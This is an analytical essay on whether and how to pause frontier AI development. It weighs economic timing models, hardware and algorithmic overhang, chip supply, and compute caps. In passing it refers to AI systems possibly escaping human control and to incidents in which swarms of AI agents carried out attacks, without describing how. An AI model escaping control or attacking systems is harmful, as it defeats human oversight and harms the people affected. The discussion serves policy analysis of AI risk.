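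In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns whether a new technology is dangerous only by waiting. The technology grows faster than the old one, but there is a 20% chance that it will have disastrous uses. If it does, the disaster takes 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors then using the technology cannot switch back. Every year without a disaster makes one less likely, so society should adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. In their examples, full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology grows at 2.6% a year and almost 60 if it grows at 3.8%.

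Acemoglu and Lensman's argument for waiting does not transfer easily to a pause on frontier AI. In their model, a year without disaster lowers the probability from 20% only to about 19%, so society would learn very little from a pause of a few months. The technology also improves at the same rate whether or not anyone uses it. The model therefore describes delaying adoption while development continues, which is roughly the opposite of stopping frontier training while people go on using existing models. Acemoglu and Lensman say that experimenting in a few sectors might be worthwhile if early adoption helped people learn about misuse.

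Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, starts from the opposite assumption, that people discover AI's harms by using it. He finds that this generally favours faster adoption, because harms come to light sooner and people can react to them. The case is stronger when adoption is reversible, but supporters of a pause doubt that it would be for the most dangerous systems. Trying out a risky customer-service bot and withdrawing it is a sensible way to learn about its harms, but deployment would be a bad way to find out whether a system can escape human control.

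Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for both kinds of learning. In their model, a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology and cannot scale it back down. The firm bears too little of the harm or gains too much from success, so it takes more risk than society would want. They prove that a regulator who does not know what the firm has learned gets the best worst-case result from an "adaptive speed limit". In each period, the regulator caps the technology at the level it would itself choose given the available evidence, and revises the cap as more evidence arrives. A pause is the special case in which the cap stays at the present level.

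Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, of the policies with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator will always have reason to stick to later. This property is useful to anyone worried about a pause outlasting its purpose. But the model has only one firm, and the regulator can fully enforce its cap, so no foreign rival can move ahead while the cap is in place. They do not claim to know where the limit should be today.

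They do think that the 2023 call for a pause now looks premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. The absence of harm is weak evidence, since a gamble with a 10% chance of disaster turns out well nine times in ten. The knowledge gained from stronger models is a better reason, and Amodei gives a similar one. He compares studying alignment on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, and calls today's models an almost endless gold mine of insight.

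One objection to Amodei's view is that if researchers in 2023 were right to wait for better models to study, perhaps researchers in 2026 should wait for the models of 2028. By that reasoning, it would always be better to pause later. Amodei's view can justify slowing down now only if current models already show the kinds of failure that matter and the next ones may be too dangerous to learn from safely. Incidents like the one with the swarm of agents suggest that the first condition is met. The second is harder to establish in advance, and it is the main point on which Amodei disagrees with those who prefer to learn by building.

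Bostrom argues that the best time to pause has probably not come yet. He expects a "safety windfall" once researchers have a system that is ready to become artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people at all kinds of tasks), because they can then test the actual system and use it to help with safety work. In his model, safety progress is very rapid for weeks or months and fast for about another year, after which the easier problems run out. These phases are assumptions, since, as Gan notes, nobody has measured how much danger a given amount of safety research removes.

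How much people learn during a pause also depends on what the pause permits. The strictest of the AI Futures Project's measures leaves no compute for research, so safety researchers could run few experiments on frontier models, and almost all learning would have to come from waiting. A pause that moved compute from building stronger models to studying current ones would be much more likely to pass the 0.3 threshold in the example.

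Even a lot of safety research may not create much option value in the strict sense. Bostrom separates research that makes a system safer, which is valuable even if it never changes anyone's mind, from research that reveals how dangerous the system is, which is useful only if decision-makers will act on the result. In his model of a series of safety tests, the best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to wait if it keeps failing. A pause with a fixed length cannot respond to test results in this way, which is an argument for ending a pause when a condition is met instead of on a set date.

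### The benefits that a pause would delay

The loss from waiting, which was 3 in the example, is largely the delay of AI's benefits. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years.

Bostrom estimates that 170,000 people die each day of disease, ageing and other causes. If a one-year pause delayed the end of all these deaths by a year, about 62 million more people would die, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Counting only deaths in the current population, the pause would be worth it if it lowered the probability of human extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. The 62 million figure is probably too high, because AI would not prevent every death and existing models would go on helping medical researchers during the pause. The required reduction in risk is therefore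 quite small, but someone who thinks a pause would reduce the risk by only 0.1 percentage points should oppose it on these grounds.

Bostrom's paper makes a similar comparison in years of life. It considers only people alive today, who he assumes have 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligence, if it went well, would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice were to launch superintelligence immediately or never, launching would increase life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone was below 97%. The threshold is this high almost entirely because of the assumed 1,400-year life expectancy. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be one third.

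People can also launch later, when safety research has reduced the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1400). If the initial risk of catastrophe is p₀ and falls at a continuous rate r, the delay that maximises expected life is

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Take an initial risk of 20%. If research reduces the risk by 5% a year, the best delay is zero, because waiting achieves too little. At 10% a year it is about eight months, and at 20% a little over three years. Then it gets shorter again, to about two and a half years at 50% and 15 months at 90%, because the work is soon done. The risk that remains at launch can still be high. In the three-year case it is about 10%.

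The death rate in this calculation seems too high for short delays. A rate of 1/40 means about 200 million deaths a year in a population of 8.2 billion, more than three times the 170,000 a day that Bostrom cites. With the lower figure, the same formula gives a delay of about eight and a half years in the case where it previously gave three. The right answer is somewhat shorter, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. But this simplification partly explains why the model produces short delays.

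Bostrom also finds that discounting future years of life by 3% a year usually lengthens the best delay, because the centuries after a successful launch then count for less. Discounting can shorten the delay if life after the launch would be much better than life now. Old, sick and poor people should generally want an earlier launch than healthy and comfortable ones. A medical breakthrough without superintelligence would make waiting less harmful, but Bostrom does not estimate how likely that is.

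The biggest assumption in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is that only people alive today count. Bostrom says in a note to the online version that he had meant to analyse the question from an impersonal perspective too, but left that out for length. In a 2003 paper, he argued that, from that perspective, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk. Someone who gives weight to future generations will therefore accept a much longer pause, provided it makes those generations more likely to exist. Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's new paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls abhorrent in the present circumstances.

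Acemoglu and Lensman reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Bostrom about large benefits. They find that when the potential damage is also large, society should eventually adopt a faster-growing technology more slowly. The damage grows with the technology's power, and most of the benefits lie so far in the future that a short delay hardly reduces them. Much of the difference arises because they model a single representative household that lives forever, so nobody dies before the benefits arrive. In Bostrom's model, such deaths are the main harm from delay.

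Bostrom summarises his practical advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly until they can build AGI, then pause for some months or a few years before scaling it up and deploying it fully. In many of his scenarios, it is best to speed up the earlier phase. He does not present this as a policy recommendation, and he lists fourteen ways a pause could backfire.

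Bostrom's pause would come later than most campaigners want, and part of it would be a delay in deployment rather than a halt to training. It would work only if developers could tell when they had reached the right point and were still able to stop there. He acknowledges that it is unclear who is currently ahead, and that the leader's advantage is a few months.

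## Computing power that accumulates during a pause

Bostrom thinks one way a pause could backfire is by creating a hardware overhang, which is compute that accumulates while a rule restricts its use for frontier development and becomes available for that use when the rule ends. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a 2023 debate among people worried about AI, explains the concern. A six-month pause might slightly slow the discovery of new methods, but chips would keep improving. When the pause ended, every company would rush to build models that used the better hardware, and one large jump would replace six months of gradual progress.

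For accumulated computing power to cause a rapid jump in AI capability after a pause, the supply of chips must keep growing during the pause, and the chips must still be useful when it ends. Governments must then let developers use them at once, and the extra computing power must quickly improve capability.

### How many chips there are, and who could train on them

The size of an overhang depends on the number of chips already in data centres, the number factories deliver during the pause, and the share of all these chips that developers could switch to training.

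Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, measures the world's stock of AI chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing power. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but that only 12 to 16 million were running because new chips take time to install. If a pause had begun then, installing the chips already sold would still have increased the operating stock by between a quarter and two-thirds.

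Production is also growing. The computing power that chip companies sell each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI notes that it rose faster in 2023, about sixfold. Total capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to a November 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

Better chips explain only a small part of this growth. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) finds that computation per dollar doubles about every two and a half years, so a fixed budget would buy only about 15% more after a six-month pause. Most of the growth comes from companies spending more, so the size of an overhang depends on whether they would keep increasing their spending during a pause.

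The share that developers could use for training is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives central estimates for five leading developers that add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and serving customers that year. If the other four did the same, the five used about 3 million H100-equivalents for research and training, or between a fifth and a quarter of the world's operating stock.

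After a pause, they might get more or less than that. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies, which would probably find other tenants during a long pause, so they might have to outbid those tenants to get the chips back. They could also divert chips from serving their own customers, or rent some of the compute that no frontier developer uses today. Having the chips together at one large site would also make it easier to train a more capable model. The computing power of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

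### Whether companies would go on buying

Jeffrey Heninger objects in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (AI Impacts, 2023) that a pause might itself reduce the supply of chips. He points out that AI is one of the main markets for graphics chips and the only market for TPUs, Google's AI chips. If developers could not train new models, they might order fewer chips. Investors might also decide that AI was no longer the next big thing and invest elsewhere.

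The industry's finances make this more plausible than it was in 2023. Annual spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion in 2026. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at five of the largest builders would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Companies that spend more than they take in need lenders and shareholders who expect growth, and a pause would remove one reason to expect it.

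On the other hand, people would still want to use the existing models. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and chip rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of the year. With supply that tight, other customers would probably take most of the chips that developers stopped using for research.

Chip orders would have to fall a long way to prevent an overhang. If the stock is growing 2.6-fold a year, new chips are arriving at an annual rate of about 96% of the present stock (the natural logarithm of 2.6). If a pause held deliveries at that rate, the stock would still almost double within a year. If deliveries fell by half, it would grow by 48%, and if they fell by four-fifths, by 19%.

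A pause might even increase investment. Gan notes that a developer whose research share is capped could buy more compute to regain its speed. A pause with a known end date could also increase investment, because a company that expects to resume training in January would want its chips ready by December. The objection is therefore fairly weak for a pause of six or twelve months, when companies have already ordered many of the chips, but much stronger for one that lasts several years and might never end.

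### How long the chips stay useful

People disagree about how long AI chips last. An AFP report on SpaceDaily cites critics who give them two or three years, while Nvidia defends the industry's usual estimate of four to six. The report also mentions a Meta study that found an annual failure rate of 9%. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, quotes an unnamed Google architect who thinks that chips in typical use survive one or two years, and three at most. The evidence for longer lives is mostly anecdotal. According to the blogger Goedecke, the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia began making in 2020. Google has claimed to have eight-year-old TPUs in constant use.

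At Meta's failure rate, 91% of chips would survive a one-year pause and 75% a three-year one. These losses are small compared with a stock that is more than doubling every year. Even at the Google architect's estimate, losses would matter mainly in a pause of two years or longer.

A chip can also become obsolete while it still works. Epoch AI looked at five chip designs from Nvidia's V100 onward and measured the time from each one's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. The median was 3.9 years, and the range was 2.3 to 4.5. Old chips can also become too expensive to run. A data centre with a limited power supply earns more from chips that do more work per watt, and CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argues that beyond some point an old chip is worth almost nothing.

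Neither problem would shrink an overhang much, because most of the world's chips are new. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* points out that sales are growing so fast that the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the total even if chips lasted forever. And if a chip is obsolete only because better ones have replaced it, the developer has more compute than before.

### What a developer could do with the extra compute

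Gan models a developer whose compute grows at a constant rate, whatever rule applies to it. Two equations describe the growth of compute and capability:

K(t) = K₀e^(Gt)

dF/dt = φ(F)(xK)^ε

K is the developer's compute after t months, and G is its growth rate. F is capability, on a scale where 0 is an AI that can fully automate software engineering and 1 is an AI that outperforms top human experts at almost every intellectual task. The developer devotes a share x of its compute to capability research. φ(F) is the productivity of that research, which rises tenfold as F goes from 0 to 1 because better models help build their successors.

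The exponent ε is the research elasticity, or how much faster research goes when it has more compute. Gan assumes a value of 1/2 for illustration, so quadrupling the compute doubles the speed. At full speed, the developer spends half its compute on capability research and gets from 0 to 1 in 18 months, a figure from the AI Futures Project.

Suppose that compute doubles every six months and the developer pauses for a year at F = 0. It then has four times as much compute as when it stopped. One possibility is to repeat the path it would have followed without the pause, with exactly the same research compute at each stage. That compute used to be half of the total and is now one eighth:

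1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8

Gan calls this a replay. Every milestone arrives exactly a year late, and the developer can use the other seven-eighths of its compute for something else. This result does not depend on the elasticity, because each stage uses the same amount of research compute as before.

The developer could instead spend the usual half of its compute on research. It would then have four times the research compute it would have had at the same capability without the pause, so its research would go √4 = 2 times as fast. If compute doubles only every twelve months, a one-year pause doubles research compute, and research goes √2, or about 1.4, times as fast.

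The delay shrinks as the developer catches up. If a milestone would have arrived in month t₀ without the pause, and the pause lasts δ months from the start, Gan shows that it now arrives in month t₁, where

e^(γt₁) = e^(γt₀) + e^(γδ) − 1, with γ = εG

With compute doubling every six months, e^(γδ) is 2 for a one-year pause. For the last milestone, t₀ is 18 and e^(γt₀) is about 2.83. The right-hand side is therefore 3.83, which gives a t₁ of about 23.2 months. The developer finishes about five months late after a twelve-month pause.

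The table applies the same formulas to three growth rates and assumes that, without a pause, the climb would take 18 months in each case.

| Compute doubles every | Compute after a one-year pause | Research speed at restart, using the usual half | Share needed for a replay | Delay at the last milestone, using the usual half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 times | 2 times | 12.5% | 5.2 months |
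| 9 months | 2.5 times | 1.6 times | 20% | 6.7 months |
| 12 months | 2 times | 1.4 times | 25% | 7.6 months |

The first row fits OpenAI's recent growth best. Epoch AI estimates that the company quadrupled its computing power in both 2024 and 2025. But developers cannot outgrow the chip industry indefinitely. In one of Epoch AI's illustrations, the two leading developers start with a fifth of the world's compute. If their compute quadruples every year while the world's triples, they would be using about 80% of the total within five years. The second row is probably a better guide for a pause of several years.

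When the pause ends in this model, capability starts to rise up to twice as fast as it otherwise would have from the same point, with no immediate jump. This is a much milder effect than the sudden leap people feared in 2023. Whether the faster rise is more dangerous is a separate question.

Longer pauses have larger effects. If compute doubled every nine months, a three-year pause would leave 16 times as much, and research would go four times as fast. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* gives far higher figures for the AI Futures Project's scenario of a decade-long slowdown. It estimates that if the agreement with China broke down in 2033, a rapid self-improvement of AI would go 25 times faster than it would have originally, and about 600 times faster if the breakdown came in 2040. Even a 25-fold acceleration would take 625 times as much compute with Gan's elasticity, but only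 25 times as much if speed rose in proportion to compute. Judging how bad a long overhang would be therefore requires a good estimate of the elasticity.

The world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. If agents do most of the research after a restart, the growth in agent capacity may matter more. With an elasticity of 1/2, a one-year pause would then make research about 2.1 times as fast, instead of 1.6 times.

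A developer could also use the surplus for safety. In one of Gan's policies, the developer puts all its compute into safety research during the pause year, then does a replay with one eighth of its compute on capability and the rest on safety. In the main scenario, this reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 2%, but customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. A version that takes less from customers has a learning phase of seven and a half months, followed by a replay with 21% of compute on capability, 40% on safety and 39% for customers. It leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, and customers lose about 4% of five-year value.

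These risk figures depend on the AI Futures Project's judgements about how well safety research works, and on the developer not using the surplus computing power to go faster. A competitive company would be tempted to use it that way, so a replay would probably need a rule that continued after the pause.

### Looking for overhangs in other technologies

If hardware overhangs are common, there should be examples outside AI. Heninger went through two collections of data on technological progress, one with 135 entries and the other with 21 case studies, and looked at several hundred graphs. He was looking for a technology that had followed a steady trend, stopped for some outside reason such as a war or a ban, and then caught up quickly because its inputs had improved in the meantime. He concluded that there were no good examples.

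The closest example was the land speed record. Progress stopped abruptly in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and did not properly resume until a jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963. Engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft during the pause, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958. Speeds rose very quickly for two years after the 1963 record but did not quite reach the old trend, and then another pause followed. Heninger adds that few people put much money into the record. Someone might have built a jet car sooner if the record had mattered more.

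Progress in optical cables better fits the expected pattern of a pause followed by a rapid return to the trend. But the pause happened because the fourth generation of cable needed three important design changes at once, while most new generations needed only one. The fourth generation therefore arrived late and brought a larger improvement. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts as new designs replaced old ones. We can learn little from either case about what happens when a government stops a technology and later allows it again.

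Prohibition in the United States, which lasted from 1920 to 1933, is a better test of that. Industrial methods improved during the ban, so alcohol producers might have returned with much lower costs. Heninger could not find usable cost data, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest a sudden fall in price. With nuclear power, even advocates do not expect an overhang. They think lighter regulation could make new reactors ten times cheaper, returning costs to the level of the 1960s. They don't claim that costs would fall a millionfold, as they would if the 1960s trend had continued unseen. In the LessWrong discussion of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, one contributor thought something similar might have happened to the US navy between the world wars, though not to the navies of other great powers.

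Heninger concludes that AI development would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate after a ban, if governments lifted it at all. The lack of examples in his search is a good reason not to treat an overhang as the default. But he does not count how many of the technologies stopped for an outside reason while their inputs kept improving. If only a handful did, the lack of examples is not very surprising.

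One of his explanations also fits AI only partly. He suggests that an input is less likely to keep improving at the same rate if the halted technology made up much of the demand for it, unlike fast cars, which use almost none of the world's jet engines. Frontier research and training used perhaps a fifth to a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. AI therefore falls between the two cases, and a pause on training would probably slow the growth of the chip supply without stopping it. A pause that also banned the use of existing models would remove far more of the demand.

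### How the surplus fades, and what a production cap would change

After a restart, the surplus shrinks as the developer catches up. In Gan's model, the extra speed depends on how far the developer still is behind its original schedule. After a one-year pause with compute doubling every six months, research at first goes twice as fast as it would have at the same capability without the pause. Seven months after the restart, the developer is seven months behind and research goes 1.5 times as fast. The developer reaches the last milestone about eleven months after the restart, when research is still about 1.35 times as fast. The overhang from a one-year pause therefore lasts about as long as the pause did, though its effect is strongest in the first few months.

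Governments could prevent much of the accumulation by limiting chip production as well as training. If the stock of compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would be almost 18 times as large after a three-year pause. If governments froze production at its present rate, the stock would roughly quadruple, before allowing for chip failures. If they stopped production, it would shrink by about a quarter at Meta's failure rate. Gan's elasticity implies that research would then restart at about 4.2 times its original speed with continued growth, twice with a freeze, and slightly below its original speed with a halt. A freeze is much less effective than a halt, but it still removes most of the overhang from a long pause. It achieves little in a short pause, because the stock nearly doubles in a year even at the present rate of production.

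The supply chain has a few obvious places to apply a cap. According to Epoch AI, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips, three companies make most of the specialised memory they use, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most complex machines that the factories need. The main exception is Huawei, which has a separate supply chain and accounted for about 6% of AI chips in 2025. A cap that left out China would let Huawei expand when other companies could not.

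A cap would also make the pause harder to reverse. Customers and safety researchers would have less compute than they would without one, and lifting the cap would not immediately make up the difference. A one-year halt in production would leave the world with at most 38% of the compute it would otherwise have had. Factories, memory makers and equipment suppliers would then have to expand together, because output grows only as fast as the slowest of them. Reversal would take even longer if governments had also destroyed chips. A training pause without a cap has the opposite problem, since developers could resume almost at once with more compute than before.

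## Algorithmic progress during a pause

Researchers would keep improving their methods during a pause that stopped only large training runs. An algorithmic overhang is the stock of methods discovered during a restriction but not yet applied at full scale. When the pause ended, a developer could use these methods along with any chips it had accumulated. If it had 2.6 times as many chips, and the new methods halved the compute needed for a given result, it could train as if it had 5.2 times as much compute as before.

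An algorithmic overhang is harder to remove than a hardware one. Chips wear out, and a chip that one developer is using is unavailable to another, whereas a method lasts indefinitely and everyone who knows it can use it at once. Governments could shrink a stock of chips, but they could not make researchers forget a method or withdraw a paper that thousands of people have downloaded. They would permanently lose the ability to keep dangerous models out of reach of people with only modest compute.

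### From small experiments to large runs

Developers usually test a new method on small models first. They train several of increasing size, with and without the change, and plot performance against compute. If the new method does better at every size, they extend both curves to the size of model they want to build and estimate how much compute the method will save. A pause on large runs would forbid only the last step, building the large model.

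The estimate is right only if the method helps big models as much as small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that the most important methods help models of different sizes by different amounts. An earlier study had concluded that better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed recent improvements one at a time from a small transformer, the design behind today's language models, and measured how much more compute it needed to perform equally well. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. They also overlapped, so multiplying their separate gains overstated the total. The multiplied gains implied that a modern transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as the older LSTM design, but the measured figure was 7.9.

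The team then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million weights. The transformer's advantage in compute efficiency grew from about eightfold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolated to the compute levels of 2023, the gain from switching from LSTMs to early transformers is about 350-fold.

The other large gain came from correcting a mistake about how to divide extra compute between making a model larger and giving it more data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended too little data, partly because their experiments used small models. The corrected rule, known as Chinchilla scaling, made little difference at the sizes they had tested but reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at the scale of 2023. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct.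 The exact figures depend on extending trends from very small models, but the two changes still made up most of the gains when the team varied the crucial slope by 25% in either direction.

If large runs stopped, researchers would have trouble telling which of their new methods worked well in large models. Some that looked promising in small models would work poorly in large ones, and researchers might discard others that would have been valuable. Nobody would know the size of the overhang until developers began testing the methods at scale.

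### How much compute discovery takes

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (not the Matthew Barnett quoted earlier) measured how much compute researchers had used to develop new methods. He listed 36 pre-training innovations that Meta and DeepSeek had used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he used the original paper to add up the operations in all its experiments and estimate the speed of the hardware, as far as the paper gave enough detail.

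Many of the innovations took very little compute to develop. The experiments that introduced the transformer used about 4 × 10^19 operations, on eight chips that together were less than a tenth as fast as one H100. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no operations, mostly because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, which their inventors could check without training a whole model. None of the 36 needed more than 4 × 10^23 operations, so a rule that banned only training runs above 10^26 operations would not have blocked any of them.

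Barnett then asked which innovations stricter rules would have blocked. He simulated a cap on the total operations a research project could use, and separately a cap on the speed of its hardware. Limiting projects to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have blocked about half of the innovations, as would limiting them to eight H100s. On his figures, a cap of 10^22 operations would have blocked 12 of the 36 innovations, and a cap of 10^23 would have blocked seven.

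Caps on operations and caps on hardware block different innovations. For example, a cap on operations would not have blocked one method for splitting a model across many chips, which needed almost no operations even though its inventors tested it on hardware equivalent to about 480 H100s.

The catalogue may understate how much compute discovery requires, because it omits failed experiments, most later tests at larger scale, and anything that closed laboratories kept secret. It also leaves out reinforcement learning and other later stages of training, which have become much more important. But it may overstate the requirement, because researchers under a cap would use compute more sparingly and might look for methods that took less of it to develop. Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

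That conclusion may not hold for much longer. The number of operations used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed a negligible number. If the trend continued, the median would reach 10^24 operations by 2028, and the median hardware would be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. A cap at that level would be far below what developers use for frontier training runs, but it could slow discovery.

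Barnett counts every innovation equally, but Gundlach and colleagues show that a few matter far more than the rest. The two most important are the transformer and the Chinchilla correction. The Chinchilla correction took about 10^23 operations to discover, so the GPT-2 cap would have blocked it. The transformer mattered far more and took so little compute to invent that the cap would easily have allowed it, but most of its benefit appeared only after developers had trained much larger models. The most worrying kind of algorithmic overhang would be a similar discovery, made with a handful of chips in the middle of a pause, whose full effect nobody would see until large runs resumed.

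### How fast methods are improving

Algorithmic progress was already fast before ChatGPT. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months.

A more recent estimate is about sixfold a year. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 38 tests into a single capability score, C, and related it to F, the number of operations used in training:

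C = k ln F + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). Ho and colleagues estimated k at 0.168 from three families of Llama models, and Δb at 0.297 a year for frontier models, so the compute needed falls by a factor of e^1.77, or about 6, each year. If training compute had stayed fixed, better methods would have raised capability by about 0.3 points a year, while the frontier actually rose by 0.55 points a year.

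The central estimate is sixfold, but the plausible range runs from no improvement to 50-fold. Most of the uncertainty comes from k, which is estimated from twelve models. The calculation also assumes that methods improve at the same rate at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues give good reason to doubt.

At a small fixed scale, progress seems to have been much slower. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. With 10^19 operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency slightly less than doubled each year. The result suggests that collecting and cleaning data, which developers could continue during a pause on training, might contribute more to the overhang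 than new designs would.

Developers can now build very capable models with less compute than outsiders had thought. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, said in a statement reported in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these models advanced the frontier, but the strongest Claude models released that year may have used more than 10^26 operations.

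A common legal threshold is 10^26 FLOPs of training compute. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), warned that a rule based on this threshold alone could fail to cover capable models. He said that relying on it had already left the agents' attack in the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25.

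### Why a fixed cap weakens

Suppose an international agreement bans all training runs above 10^26 operations. If methods improve g-fold a year, then after t years a run at the limit produces a model that would have needed 10^26 × g^t operations at the start. At sixfold a year, the limit after two years permits what used to need

10^26 × 6² = 3.6 × 10^27 operations.

The unchanged cap has become 36 times as permissive. If the pause also slowed algorithmic progress to twofold a year, the effective compute allowed after two years would be 10^26 × 2² = 4 × 10^26. To stay equally strict, the cap would have to fall as fast as methods improved, to 10^26 / g^t after t years, where g is the annual improvement factor.

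| Years after the start | What a fixed cap of 10^26 permits, at sixfold a year | Equally strict cap, at sixfold a year | What a fixed cap of 10^26 permits, at twofold a year | Equally strict cap, at twofold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^26 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10^28 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 8 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^25 |

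If algorithmic efficiency improved sixfold a year, regulators would have to halve the cap on training compute roughly every four and a half months to offset the gains. A single cut from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would offset only about 15 months of progress.

A falling cap is also harder to enforce. If an H100 performs 10^15 operations a second and a training run uses 40% of that, 10^26 operations take about 29,000 chips running for 100 days. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, about 800 chips could do an equivalent run after two years, and inspectors would have far more places to watch.

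Slowing research matters more in a long pause than in a short one. After six months, a fixed compute cap permits about 2.4 times as much effective compute as at the start if methods improve sixfold a year, and 1.4 times as much if they improve twofold. After three years, it permits 216 times as much at the faster rate and eight times as much at the slower one. In either case, developers would probably have fewer new methods than if they had never paused, but they would have more than when the pause began, and they would keep them after it was lifted.

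Algorithmic progress under a compute cap might be slower than the usual estimates even if researchers worked as hard as before, because developers could not use larger training runs, where their new methods may help more. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations one year and 3 × 10^25 the next. The second model would have needed 10^26 operations with the old methods, so the company reports roughly a threefold gain. If it had used the new methods with only 10^25 operations, the gain would have been 2.5-fold. Over two years, these gains would compound to ninefold and 6.25-fold respectively. Some of the missing gain would return once the company could scale up again.

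Regulators could avoid some of these problems by limiting a measure of the model itself instead of its training compute. OpenAI's Pachocki suggested limits based partly on pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training (lower is better). Such a limit would not weaken as pre-training methods improved, because better methods would bring developers to it sooner. But Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it would miss gains from reinforcement learning. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index, according to figures from Kaplan's article in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. Kaplan also worries that a limit on loss would push developers towards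 reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

Limiting capability directly, the obvious alternative, is also becoming harder. In November, the evaluation group METR reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

### Whether research can stop as well as training

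A government could limit experiments on algorithms, though it could not stop people from thinking about them. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose capping the share of its compute that a company uses to make models more capable, whether through training or through experiments on algorithms and data. An independent auditor would check the company's records. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay by a year an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration in progress as AI improves AI.

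Someone would have to decide which experiments a pause restricts. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that the boundary is unclear and would rather restrict some harmless work than let useful capability research through. They treat work that needs very little compute as negligible. That is sensible for an auditor with limited time, but a quarter of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed almost no compute. A compute cap would probably slow the development of new methods much more than it would reduce the chance of a single breakthrough that needs little compute.

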